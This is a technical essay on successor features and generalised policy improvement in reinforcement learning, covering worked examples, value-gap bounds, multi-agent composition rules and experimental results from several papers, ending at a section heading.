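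The features are harder to obtain. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that the reward functions of earlier tasks can serve as features. A policy's successor features are then its ordinary action values under each of those rewards. A developer with policies trained on ten tasks would evaluate each policy under all ten rewards, and could then compute its value for any weighted sum of those rewards.

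### Combining two policies

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. A heap of three bottles and one can is one step to the left, and a heap of one bottle and four cans is one step to the right. The robot picks up a whole heap when it reaches it, and it can take each heap only once. It can also wait. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The robot learned policy A in a task with a reward of 1 per bottle and −1 per can, so the weights are (1, −1). Policy A takes the left heap and then waits. Policy B, learned in the opposite task with weights (−1, 1), takes the right heap and then waits. From the junction, the feature sums are (3, 1) for A and (1, 4) for B.

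Dot products now give the value of either policy for any prices. If only bottles pay, A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. If bottles and cans both pay 1, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. The robot could simply follow whichever policy is worth more, but it can do better by choosing again in every state. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) picks the action with the highest score under any stored policy:

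π(s) = the action a that maximises (max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w)

Each score assumes that the robot takes action a once and then follows one stored policy. For example, if the robot goes right and then follows A, it takes the right heap and comes back for the left one two steps later. The feature sums are (1, 4) + 0.81 × (3, 1) = (3.43, 4.81), which give a value of 8.24 when each item has a reward of 1. Going left and then following B has a value of 8.05, so under GPI the robot goes right.

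| New weights (bottle, can) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3.81 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 8.24 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −5 | 0 |

In the last row, both stored policies collect something that costs money. Waiting one step and then following A scores 0.9 × −4 = −3.6, the best score available, so the robot waits. The scores are the same at every later step, so it never picks anything up. GPI earns the best possible value in all three rows and, in this small example, for every choice of weights.

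### Why GPI is never worse than the best stored policy

Barreto and colleagues proved that if every stored action value is within ε of the correct one, then for every state, action and stored policy πᵢ

Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

Assume first that the stored values are exact, and let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value of action a in state s under any stored policy. Suppose the agent takes action a in s, reaches s′, and then receives a final reward equal to Q_max for the action that GPI chooses there. GPI chooses the action with the highest Q_max, so this reward is at least the value of s′ under any stored policy. The agent's expected return is therefore at least Q_max(s, a).

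The same argument applies at the next step. Replacing the stored value at s′ with the reward from one more step plus the discounted stored value at the following state cannot lower the total. As these replacements continue, the discounted stored value shrinks to zero, leaving only the rewards that GPI collects. Their discounted sum is at least Q_max(s, a).

With approximate values, each replacement can lose up to (1 + γ)ε, which adds up to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) over time. Converting from approximate to true values can lose another ε, for a total of up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The same bound applies to an agent that acts on a single inaccurate value function. With GPI, however, ε is the largest error in the whole library, and taking a maximum tends to select overestimated values, so adding a badly estimated policy can make GPI worse.

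### How close must the stored tasks be?

Being no worse than the best stored policy is little comfort if all of them are bad. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the transfer loss, using the distance between the new weights w and the nearest stored weights wⱼ:

Q∗(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector. The proof combines two earlier results. The rewards of two tasks differ by at most φ_max times the distance between their weights, so this product can replace ε_R in the transfer-loss bound for equal dynamics. That limits the loss of the nearest stored policy, and GPI does at least as well, apart from the term for approximation error.

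For the two heaps, φ_max is √17, or about 4.12, and the weights (1, 1) are a distance of 2 from both stored tasks. The bound is 165, while the true loss is zero and the best possible value is 8.24. Most of the excess arises because the bound allows for a reward difference at every step, whereas each heap gives a reward only once.

One could cover the space of weights with stored tasks so that every new task is close to a stored one. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and exact successor features, keeping the loss below 1 requires a stored task whose weights are within 0.05 of the new task's weights. A square grid over weights between −1 and 1 then needs 841 policies for two features and 2.56 million for four.

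Far fewer policies may be enough if they are well chosen. Alver and Precup (2021) proved in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that n policies can suffice for n features. They assume deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect independently of one another. Each policy comes from a task with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on the others, so it collects everything of one kind and nothing else. GPI over these policies then earns the highest possible total undiscounted reward for every choice of weights. Because the reward is undiscounted, the theorem does not show that the agent collects it quickly.

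Policies A and B come from tasks of this kind, although the mixed heaps break the independence assumption. Two tasks with weights (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would be a poor choice. Combining their weights can give any prices, but the best policy in both is to stand still. With new weights of (1, 1), GPI would take the heap on the right, since each score assumes one free action before the robot follows a stored policy. After that, every action would score zero, and the robot might never fetch the heap on the left. If both heaps were two steps away, it might not move at all. Barreto and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2018 and left open how to choose a set of policies that works well across tasks.

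*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that successor features evaluate old policies quickly but do not directly yield the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. It adds that features chosen in advance may miss something important about the environment.

### Rewards that the features do not fit

A new reward r may not be a weighted sum of the features. The agent can still use the closest reward r′ that is, and compute its scores from that. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues bounds the loss in this case by

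2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r′‖ + min over j of ‖r′ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖ ‖ is the largest difference between two rewards in any state and for any action, and rⱼ is the reward of stored task j. At γ = 0.9, a misfit of 0.05 per step adds at most 1 to the loss.

They tested this in a simulated 3D room with four kinds of object, where the agent saw only images from its own viewpoint. One set of training tasks always gave the third and fourth kinds the same reward, so the features learned from it could not represent a task that valued them differently. Transfer was worse on some of these tasks, but the effect was generally small.

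With a full set of training tasks, GPI reached good policies on new tasks almost immediately, because the agent had to estimate only four weights. Agents that used ordinary reinforcement learning took far longer, though on some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed GPI. A version that started from GPI and then learned a specialised policy outperformed the others on almost every task.

The original 2016 experiments were simpler but covered many more tasks. An agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the rewards changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. A method that reuses old policies without re-evaluating them earned roughly twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning, and successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of that method.

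### Value functions that take the task as an input

Storing a separate value function for each task ignores similarities between tasks. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) instead trained one network, V(s, g), that takes a state s and a goal g. In their main design, one part of the network turns the state into a vector, another part turns the goal into a vector, and the value is the dot product of the two.

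They trained such a network on half of the possible goals in a small maze, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, a network trained on goals in only three of the rooms also produced workable policies for goals in the fourth. This depends on the goals sharing something that the network can learn. Unlike GPI, the network doesn't guarantee that its policy for a new goal will be at least as good as an old policy.

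Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, combined the two ideas. Their network learns ψ(s, a, z), where z is the weight vector of the task for which a policy is optimal, and so identifies that policy. The value of the policy in a task with weights w is

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

The network can therefore estimate successor features for policies that no training task required, and GPI can run over any list of values for z. Including the new task's weights in the list makes the distance term in the bound zero, but the network must then estimate the successor features of an unfamiliar policy, which may increase ε. Using only the training tasks' weights keeps ε small but leaves the distance unchanged.

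An example by Borsa and colleagues shows why new policies can be necessary. A traveller can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or pay a small search cost to find places that serve both coffee and food. The two stored policies, one for coffee only and one for food only, go to the café or the restaurant even after a search, so GPI computes no benefit from searching. If the traveller values both equally, a stored policy earns 0.71, while a place that serves both equally well gives 1 before the search cost. The universal network was trained on the same two tasks but also learned policies for random weights in between, and it came close to the best result.

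In the 3D room, however, GPI over the four training policies did better than directly using the network's policy for the new task. Adding that policy to the four sometimes lowered performance, especially when some rewards were negative. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider range of policies, the direct approach did almost as well.

### What must stay the same

All of this assumes that the dynamics are fixed and that there is a single decision maker. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that every task has the same transition probabilities and features.

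The first premise is necessary because ψ depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the right heap lies behind a door that a second robot holds open. The old partner always held it open, but a new one opens it with probability 0.1 at each step. The correct feature sums for B from the junction fall from (1, 4) to (0.53, 2.11), because the robot usually has to wait. The rewards at the heaps are still 4 and 5, so fitting the weights to observed rewards gives (1, 1) as before, with no sign that the stored sums are wrong.

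| First move, weights (1, 1) | Score from stored sums | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then back for the left heap | 8.24 | 4.34 |
| Left, then back for the right heap | 8.05 | 6.13 |

GPI still goes right and loses 1.79. The stored sums overestimate both plans, and the error is larger for the one that starts at the door.

If the robot knows how often the door opens, it can apply the new probabilities to its first move and use the stored sums from then on. The score for going right is now only 4.55, so the robot goes left. The score for going left is still 8.05, which is too high because the stored sums assume the door will be open later. *Robust Successor Features* uses this kind of correction and also writes the transition probabilities as weighted sums of features, so the agent can insert new weights for both rewards and dynamics. The correction is exact only for the first step, and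 the remaining error can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². The paper's bound for GPI also requires every stored task to have similar dynamics, not just the nearest one, because any stored policy may supply the highest score.

The paper tests the method on a three-by-four grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The method and the universal network of Borsa and colleagues were trained on the same four combinations of slipping and step cost. Over a range of new combinations, the average error in the action values was 0.063 with the correction and 0.131 without it, and the agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states instead of 86.7%. As with the cart, poor value estimates did not always lead to poor decisions. A version trained with a single step cost had the largest value error, 0.263, but still chose the best action in 91.3% of states.

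The second premise holds for a team if one controller chooses the joint action, and the GPI proof then applies unchanged. If each teammate recombines its own stored values, the proof does not apply, because the dynamics each agent faces depend on its teammates' choices.

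## Is it safe for each teammate to recombine its own stored values?

Separate choices may still work without a proof, and they need much less computation because they avoid a search through every joint action. Zhao and Li test the practice directly by comparing two ways of using a library of joint policies. Each joint policy tells every agent in the team what to do in every state.

In synchronised composition, the whole team follows one stored policy at a time. At each step, the team compares the stored policies' values in the current state under the new reward, and every agent takes its action from the policy with the highest value.

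In independent composition, each agent applies GPI to its own stored values:

πᵢ(s) = the action aᵢ that maximises (max over k of ψᵢ^k(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ)

Here wᵢ are agent i's reward weights, and ψᵢ^k(s, aᵢ) is the expected discounted sum of agent i's features if it takes action aᵢ in state s while its teammates follow stored policy k, and all agents follow k afterwards. Each agent therefore counts only its own reward, while the team's value is the sum over all agents.

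### Switching together

Synchronised composition is never worse than any stored policy, provided the stored values are correct. Let M(s) be the highest value of any stored joint policy in state s, let k be the policy that attains it, and let a be its joint action. The Bellman equation for k gives

M(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^k(s′) ≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′)

because M(s′) is at least V^k(s′). One step of actual reward followed by the discounted M(s′) is therefore worth at least M(s). Repeating this at every later step, as in the proof for GPI, shows that the team collects at least M(s).

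Synchronised composition considers only joint actions that some stored policy would take. The proof needs no assumption about how the agents affect each other, because the team always acts as it did when the values were measured.

The team can even do better than its best stored policy by switching between stored policies partway through a task, as the robot did when it collected both heaps.

If all agents see the full state and break ties in the same way, each can work out alone which stored policy the team will use. But the whole team must use that same policy, even if one stored policy is right for the traffic signals on main roads and another for those on side streets.

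### A task in which separate choices fail

Zhao and Li construct a task with two agents and two steps. At the first step, each agent picks action 0 or 1. If they pick the same action, they move to a state we can call "match", and otherwise to "mismatch". Each then acts once more. There is no discounting, and each agent's reward depends only on the state and its own action. Multiplying the features by the weights gives these rewards:

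| State | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Match | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Mismatch | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library holds two joint policies. Both start with (0, 1), meaning that agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, which leads to mismatch. The first policy then plays (0, 0) and earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The second plays (1, 0) instead and earns 213. The best possible total is 321.

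Under independent composition, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will play 1, as it does in both stored policies. Agent 1 therefore scores action 0, which would produce a mismatch, at 33 + 101 = 134 and action 1 at 84. Agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will play 0, so it scores action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and action 1 at 94 + 59 = 153.

Both agents play 0, so they end up in match. Agent 1 then plays 1, the best it can do there, agent 2 plays 0, and the team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268. That is 19 less than the first stored policy earns, but more than the second policy's 213, whereas the paper's abstract describes a failure worse than every policy in the library. The example can easily be made to fit that description by removing the second policy. Both agents would still make the same choices, and 268 would then be below everything in the library.

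Zhao and Li blame outdated values. Agent 1 expected 134 and received 93, because its stored value described a teammate that would play 1.

That is only part of the explanation. Agent 2's forecast of 175 was exactly right, but its choice lowered the total, because it gained 22 while agent 1 lost 41. Correcting agent 1's forecast would not have helped either. If agent 1 had predicted that agent 2 would play 0, it would have played 1 to reach mismatch, and the team would have earned 264.

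Suppose instead that both agents score their actions by the team's total reward but still assume that the other acts as before. Agent 1 then prefers action 1, by 297 to 287, and agent 2 also prefers action 1, by 287 to 244. They reach match with (1, 1) and earn the full 321. In this task, ignoring the teammate's reward does more harm than assuming that the teammate still acts as before.

Outdated forecasts alone can still lower the team's reward. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway and share one reward. They earn 1 if both wait, 2 if only the first goes, 1.5 if only the second goes, and 0 if both go and collide. Under the stored policy, both wait. Each robot assumes that the other will wait, so both go and the team earns 0 instead of 1.

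Outdated values do not always make the team worse off. In another example by Zhao and Li, independent composition earns 6.2 even though its values are also wrong, while the best stored policy earns 4.2 and the optimum is 6.6.

### When are separate choices safe?

Zhao and Li give two requirements that are together sufficient for safe recombination. The agents' separate choices must form a best joint action, and the stored values must still be correct after every agent has recombined. They consider the first requirement met in the two-step task because each state has a single best joint action. But their proof holds only if the agents pick that action, and they don't at the first step.

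Both problems disappear if each agent's next state and reward depend only on its own state and action. Each agent then faces a single-agent problem, so its teammates' behaviour can't make its stored values wrong, and the GPI theorem applies to that problem.

For example, suppose one stored policy is worth 10 to the first agent and 2 to the second, and another is worth 3 to the first and 9 to the second. Either policy gives the team a total of 12. Independent composition gives the first agent at least 10 and the second at least 9, so the team gets at least 19.

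Zhao and Li also state that independent composition is at least as good as synchronised composition in such cases. Their proof assumes that the value of synchronised composition equals that of the best stored policy, but synchronised composition can do better, as with the two heaps. The proof therefore shows only that independent composition is never worse than any stored policy.

Separate movements are not enough if the rewards are linked. For linked rewards, Zhao and Li use a condition called supermodularity, which means that one agent's gain from raising its action never falls when another agent raises its own. With two agents and two actions, and g as the joint GPI score, it says

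g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) ≥ g(1, 0) + g(0, 1)

The doorway example violates this condition because 0 + 1 is less than 2 + 1.5. Each robot's move is an improvement only if the other stays put. If the stored policies' scores for joint actions are linear in the features and differ only by a constant, the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities in the reward weights, so an engineer can check a new reward without running the team.

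Supermodularity alone does not lead separate agents to the best joint action. Suppose the heavy cart moves only if both robots push, each push carries a penalty of 0.1, and under a stored policy both robots always wait. In the bay, pushing together scores −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8, pushing alone scores −0.1, and waiting scores 0. These scores are supermodular, but neither robot gains by pushing alone, so the cart stays where it is. Zhao and Li avoid this case in their proof by also assuming that the joint value is a sum of per-agent scores, which excludes much of the teamwork for which the condition would be useful.

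### Choosing in turn

Agents can also choose one after another, which is a middle way between one shared choice and fully separate ones. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dimitri Bertsekas has each agent choose knowing what the earlier ones have chosen and assuming that the later ones will follow a given base policy. The result is never worse than the base policy, because no agent makes a change that lowers the team's score given the choices already made.

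At the doorway, the first robot goes, and the second sees this and waits, so the team earns 2. In the two-step task, agents that choose in turn from the first stored policy reach the optimum of 321 whichever agent chooses first. With ten agents and five actions each, choosing in turn takes 50 evaluations per step instead of nearly 9.8 million.

The method can get stuck where no agent can improve the outcome alone, as with the robots that both wait by the heavy cart. Bertsekas speculates that such base policies are unlikely in practice.

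His result concerns one base policy, but the proof for synchronised composition extends it to a library of stored policies. That proof needs only a joint action that scores at least M(s) under some stored policy. The team can therefore start from the synchronised choice and let agents revise it in turn, as long as no revision lowers the joint action's highest score across the stored policies. This requires values of joint actions for the whole team's reward, which agents don't have if they store only their own values.

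### Collisions on a grid

Zhao and Li measure the failure in a five-by-five grid world. Two agents move for 40 steps and collect reward near resource cells. When both try to enter the same cell, they collide with probability κ. A collision blocks one agent and gives the team a penalty of 2. The successor features cover the resources but leave out the penalty. The library has four joint policies.

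In one task, the agents' best regions are far apart and the agents never collide. Independent composition earns about 38 at every κ, while synchronised composition earns about 23. Even centralised GPI, which compares all joint actions, earns only about 24. It scores each joint action as if the whole team will follow a single stored policy after that step, so it also has trouble sending agents to different goals.

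In the other task, both agents want the same region:

| κ | Synchronised | Independent | Centralised GPI | Collision rate, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 32.59 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 31.36 | 29.96 | 31.71 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.65 | 0.225 |
| 0.75 | 31.15 | 13.67 | 29.38 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 28.62 | 0.369 |

Independent composition performs best of the three methods when collisions are impossible, but worst once κ reaches 0.25. With five agents and κ = 1, it earns −37.00, while synchronised composition earns 47.29.

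Centralised GPI also performs worse than synchronised composition, even though it has a single decision maker, because its scores leave out the penalty for collisions. It may therefore pick joint actions that none of the stored policies would take and that lead to collisions. The bound for rewards that do not fit the features is too loose to help here. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95 and a misfit of 2 per step, it allows a loss of 80.

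Synchronised composition avoids large penalties only because its four stored policies rarely bring the agents into conflict. When Zhao and Li add a fifth policy that sends both agents to the contested region, the return rises from 31.52 to 38.72 at κ = 0 but falls from 31.24 to 7.08 at κ = 1. The scores leave out the penalty, so the new policy scores highest and the team keeps following it.

Synchronised composition is safe only if the stored values include everything the team is rewarded or penalised for, although Zhao and Li call it "unconditionally safe". A developer could add collisions as another feature, or measure the full return of each stored policy before using it.

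### Learning how to combine

Zhao and Li propose a learned alternative, multi-agent universal successor feature approximators (MA-USFA). It has two layers.

The lower layer extends the universal network of Borsa and colleagues. It predicts an agent's successor features from the state, the agent's own action, the policy the agent follows and its teammates' reward weights. Teammates with different weights will probably behave differently, so including these weights means the prediction is no longer limited to one fixed set of partners. It is still an average over the ways teammates with those weights might act.

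The upper layer, the composer, takes as input the state, all agents' weights and the lower layer's scores, and picks a stored policy for each agent. At first, it makes the same choices as independent composition. The lower layer is then frozen, and the composer learns from the team's rewards from following its choices. With two agents, training the composer takes 1,000 episodes, in addition to 8,000 for the lower layer. The team can then use the trained composer for new reward weights without further training.

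Zhao and Li write that MA-USFA matches or exceeds every fixed rule. Its average over the eight grid settings with two agents is 34.70, compared with about 28 for each of the three fixed rules. The individual settings look different:

| Task and κ | Best fixed rule | MA-USFA | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions, 0 | 38.73 (independent) | 38.40 | 38.69 |
| Separate regions, 0.5 | 38.23 (independent) | 38.17 | 38.35 |
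| Separate regions, 1 | 38.31 (independent) | 38.25 | 38.48 |
| Shared region, 0 | 38.77 (independent) | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| Shared region, 0.25 | 31.71 (centralised GPI) | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Shared region, 0.5 | 31.27 (synchronised) | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| Shared region, 0.75 | 31.15 (synchronised) | 30.71 | 30.67 |
| Shared region, 1 | 31.24 (synchronised) | 31.18 | 30.33 |

In every row, the best fixed rule scores slightly higher than MA-USFA, by 0.06 to 0.44. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between the three evaluation runs, so it is fair to say that MA-USFA matches the best fixed rule, but not that it exceeds it. Choosing the best fixed rule for each setting would give an average of 34.93. MA-USFA's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing which rule that is.

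Another table in the paper gives a less reassuring result for the shared region at κ = 0.5. With the same four stored policies, it lists MA-USFA at 28.34 instead of 30.94, which is clearly below synchronised composition's 31.27. The paper does not explain why the two MA-USFA figures differ.

There is no proof that MA-USFA is safe. Zhao and Li argue that it can only improve, because it starts from independent composition and training moves it towards higher team value. But learning from sampled rewards can also make a policy worse. Even if MA-USFA were always at least as good as independent composition, that would guarantee little at κ = 1.

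Larger teams provide better evidence for the method. With five agents in the shared region and κ = 1, MA-USFA earns 66.34, about 19 more than synchronised composition and slightly more than retraining. Retraining is meant to be the upper limit in these experiments, but it had only 4,000 episodes per task, and even synchronised composition sometimes beats it. The composer also has an advantage over the fixed rules because it is trained with the collision penalty, which their scores leave out.

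The larger test simulates traffic signals at 196 intersections in Manhattan. The reward combines queue length, waiting time, speed and pressure (a measure of congestion). In one version all signals share the same weights, and in the other each intersection has its own.

| Weights | Rule | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
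| Shared | Independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared | MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Individual | Synchronised | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Individual | Independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Individual | MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

The two fixed rules perform about the same, even though neighbouring intersections affect each other and independent composition has no guarantee here. Independent composition even does slightly worse when each intersection has its own weights, where it should have the advantage. Zhao and Li draw no conclusion from which rule does better.

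MA-USFA is well ahead of both, though the paper does not report how much results vary between runs. Its mean travel time with shared weights is the longest of the three, at 288 seconds. Zhao and Li attribute this to about 150 long trips that the other rules never complete. The traffic test does not include retrained policies, so the evidence that MA-USFA performs as well as retraining comes only from the grid.

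Increasing the library from one stored policy to five again made synchronised composition worse, lowering its return for shared weights from 2032 to 1993. MA-USFA's gain over the single-policy return is 6.5%.

### Earlier methods

Researchers used per-agent recombination before anyone had worked out when it is safe. *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement* (de Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan, 2024) describes a method in which agents build up a shared set of policies and combine them for any preference between objectives, with no further training. The method produced effective behaviour in a multi-agent version of a standard test problem and in traffic control for both vehicles and pedestrians. According to Zhao and Li, the work does not establish a guarantee for the team.

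Other methods use the stored values only to guide exploration. In *Efficient Exploration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transferable Successor Features*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) first train a team on a set of basic tasks, then use the resulting successor features to help it explore a new task. This sped up learning in cooperative box-pushing and in a predator-prey game.

In *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the target task together with similar tasks and sometimes choose actions for those tasks instead. The method targets games in which two predators must catch the prey together and a lone attempt brings a penalty, so agents easily learn not to try at all. In both methods the team keeps learning on the target task, so a wrong stored value can waste time but need not determine the final policy.

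*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler situation, in which only one agent, the learner, recombines its stored values. Its teammates follow fixed policies that it has never encountered. There is again a single decision maker, but the new teammates change the dynamics. Nigam and colleagues state explicitly that GPI's guarantee does not hold in this case.

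They try to limit the damage with difference rewards. The learner's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received on average if the learner had acted at random:

Δr = r(s, a) − average over b of r(s, a with the learner's action replaced by b)

If a teammate picks up an object worth 1, the learner's action made no difference and Δr is 0. If the learner picks it up using the only one of its five actions that would work, Δr is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Values based on Δr depend less on what the old teammates contributed.

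The main test is a game in which two agents collect red, orange and yellow objects. In one experiment, the learner had trained with one partner that left it the red objects and another that left it the orange ones. The new partner collects only yellow, so the learner should switch to orange once the red objects are gone. It does so with difference rewards but not with ordinary team values, because with team values its first stored policy is still valued as if the partner will collect everything else.

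The table gives the learner's return as a percentage of that of an agent trained with the new partner from the start:

| Stored skills that the new partner calls for | GPI, difference rewards | GPI, team rewards | Best single stored policy | One policy trained with all earlier partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 95.9% | 87.4% | 79.6% | 74.2% |
| All | 94.5% | 82.0% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| None | 69.7% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% |

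In the last row, GPI does worse than following a single policy from its library throughout, which the theorem rules out when the dynamics stay the same. The learner switched policies at the wrong times because it relied on scores computed with its old partners. Difference rewards also make the result worse in that row.

A harder test is the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two agents in a small kitchen must complete the steps of a recipe in the right order. GPI with difference rewards reached 35.9% of the return of an agent trained with the new partner. The single policy trained with all earlier partners reached 5.4%, and the best stored policy reached 1.6%. The learner's two stored policies had learned to add either onions or tomatoes, but the new partner preferred to handle the dishes and left both ingredients to the learner.

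## What do the bounds say when an agent is replaced, added or removed?

A learner that meets a new partner, as in the cooking game of Nigam and colleagues, faces new dynamics. Bounding the resulting error in the stored values requires the transition gap, which nobody can measure before the new partner has played. Mahajan and colleagues instead compute the gaps from a description of the agents. An engineer who knows what each old robot and the new one can do could work out, before any trial, how far off the stored values might be.

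### From lists of abilities to a distance between teams

Each agent i has a capability vector cᵢ and an influence weight λᵢ, which sets how much its abilities count in the team. The influence weights add up to 1. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in both, so they depend on the team only through the weighted average

c̄ = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₙcₙ

The model is easiest to picture when the entries of each capability vector are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

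R(s) = Σ c̄ₖ Rₖ(s)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ c̄ₖ Pₖ(s′ | s, a)

where the sums run over the abilities k, and a is the joint action. Rₖ and Pₖ are the rewards and transition probabilities of a team that has ability k and nothing else. The dynamics work like a lottery. At each step, chance picks one agent with probability equal to its influence, then one of that agent's abilities, and that ability alone decides what happens next.

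The reward formula has the same form as in successor features, with Rₖ as the features and c̄ as the weights. A bound is needed because a change in abilities, such as a stronger motor or a better sensor, usually changes the dynamics as well as the rewards. If it changed only the rewards, stored feature sums would give the old policy's exact value for any new team.

To compare two teams, take half the summed differences between their averages:

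D = ½ Σ |c̄ₖ′ − c̄ₖ|

D is 0 for teams with the same mix of abilities and 1 for teams with no ability in common. It is the share of the mix that has moved from some abilities to others. If every Rₖ(s) lies between 0 and s_max, moving a share D changes the reward by at most s_max D. It changes the next-state probabilities by at most 2D in total, because each unit taken from one distribution goes to another. So ε_R ≤ s_max D and ε_P ≤ 2D, and the value-gap bound becomes

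|V_T(s) − V_S(s)| ≤ D (s_max + 2γ V_mid) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and s_max = 1, no value exceeds 10 and V_mid is at most 5. The bound is then 100D, which is informative only if D is below 0.1. If the new team reuses the old team's policy, the transfer loss is at most twice the bound, or 200D, which is uninformative once D reaches 0.05.

Lobel and Parr's formula does better here as well. With the same numbers it gives 100D/(1 + 9D), which never exceeds 10.

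### Replacing, adding and removing

The remaining work is to find D for each kind of change. Write d(x, y) for half the summed differences between two capability vectors.

If a new agent takes over agent i's place and influence, only one term of the average changes, so

D = λᵢ d(cᵢ, cᵢ′)

A newcomer with influence λ leaves a share 1 − λ for the others. If they keep their relative influence, the new average is (1 − λ)c̄ + λc_new, and

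D = λ d(c_new, c̄)

Removing an agent is the same step in reverse. If agent j leaves and the others scale up their influence to compensate, D is λⱼ times the distance between agent j and the average of the remaining agents.

The table applies these formulas to a team of two specialists, with capabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to a team of ten with five specialists of each kind. All members of a team have equal influence.

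| Change | D | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents: replace (0, 1) with (0.2, 0.8) | 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Two agents: replace (0, 1) with (1, 0) | 0.5 | 50 | 9.1 |
| Two agents: remove (0, 1) | 0.5 | 50 | 9.1 |
| Two agents: add (1, 0) | 0.167 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Ten agents: replace a (0, 1) with (1, 0) | 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Ten agents: remove a (0, 1) | 0.056 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Ten agents: add (1, 0) | 0.045 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

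Changing one member matters less in the larger team only because each member has less influence. If one of the ten robots had half of all the influence, replacing it with its opposite would give a D of 0.5, just as in the team of two.

The formulas don't help with choosing the influence weights. If an agent joining the pair had an influence of 0.1 instead of 1/3, the bound would be 5 instead of 16.7. An engineer can read a motor's torque off a data sheet, but has to estimate influence from how teams behave, and the new agent has not yet been part of a team.

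### A third agent joins

The addition to the pair is worth working through. The first two agents have equal influence, so their average is (½, ½). A third with capabilities (1, 0) and influence 1/3 moves it to (⅔, ⅓), and D is 1/6. The reward gap is then at most 1/6 and the transition gap at most 1/3. The value-gap bound is

(1/6 + 0.9 × 1/3 × 5) / 0.1 = 16.7

The theorem of Mahajan and colleagues has an extra factor of 1/γ, which raises the bound to about 18.5. All values lie between 0 and 10, so we already knew the gap could not exceed 10.

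The true gap can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose the agents look after a machine that yields a reward of 1 for each step it runs. The machine runs at the next step if the lottery picks the first ability and stands still if it picks the second. With the original pair, the machine runs half the time, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 5.5 if it is running now and 4.5 if it is not. With the third agent, it runs two thirds of the time and these values rise to 7 and 6, so the gap is 1.5 in both cases.

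Most of the excess comes from V_mid. The two old values differ by only 1, so half the spread is 0.5. The rewards depend only on whether the machine is running, so ε_R is 0. With these numbers, the bound is 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5, which is exact.

### Misjudged abilities and imperfect linearity

Teams may also plan with capability vectors that are slightly wrong. Suppose each estimate is within a distance δ of the truth. The team's weighted average is then also off by at most δ, however many agents there are, because the influence weights add up to 1. With the numbers from the running example, the computed value may be wrong by up to 100δ, and a policy that is best for the estimated team may lose up to 200δ. An error of 0.05 in every vector therefore allows a loss of 10, so the bound gives no guarantee at that level of error.

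This is the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction, as could happen if one faulty test bench measured every robot. Independent errors partly cancel. With ten agents of equal influence and two abilities, such errors of typical size 0.05 shift the average by about 0.016, which gives a value error of about 1.6.

Mahajan and colleagues also cover teams for which the linear model is only approximately right. Let rewards depart from the model by up to η_R and next-state probabilities by up to η_P, summed over next states. The two teams may depart in opposite directions, so the value-gap bound grows by

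2 (η_R + γ η_P V_mid) / (1 − γ)

With η_R = 0.01 and η_P = 0.02, this adds 2 to the bound, even if the two teams have the same average abilities.

### Abilities that interact

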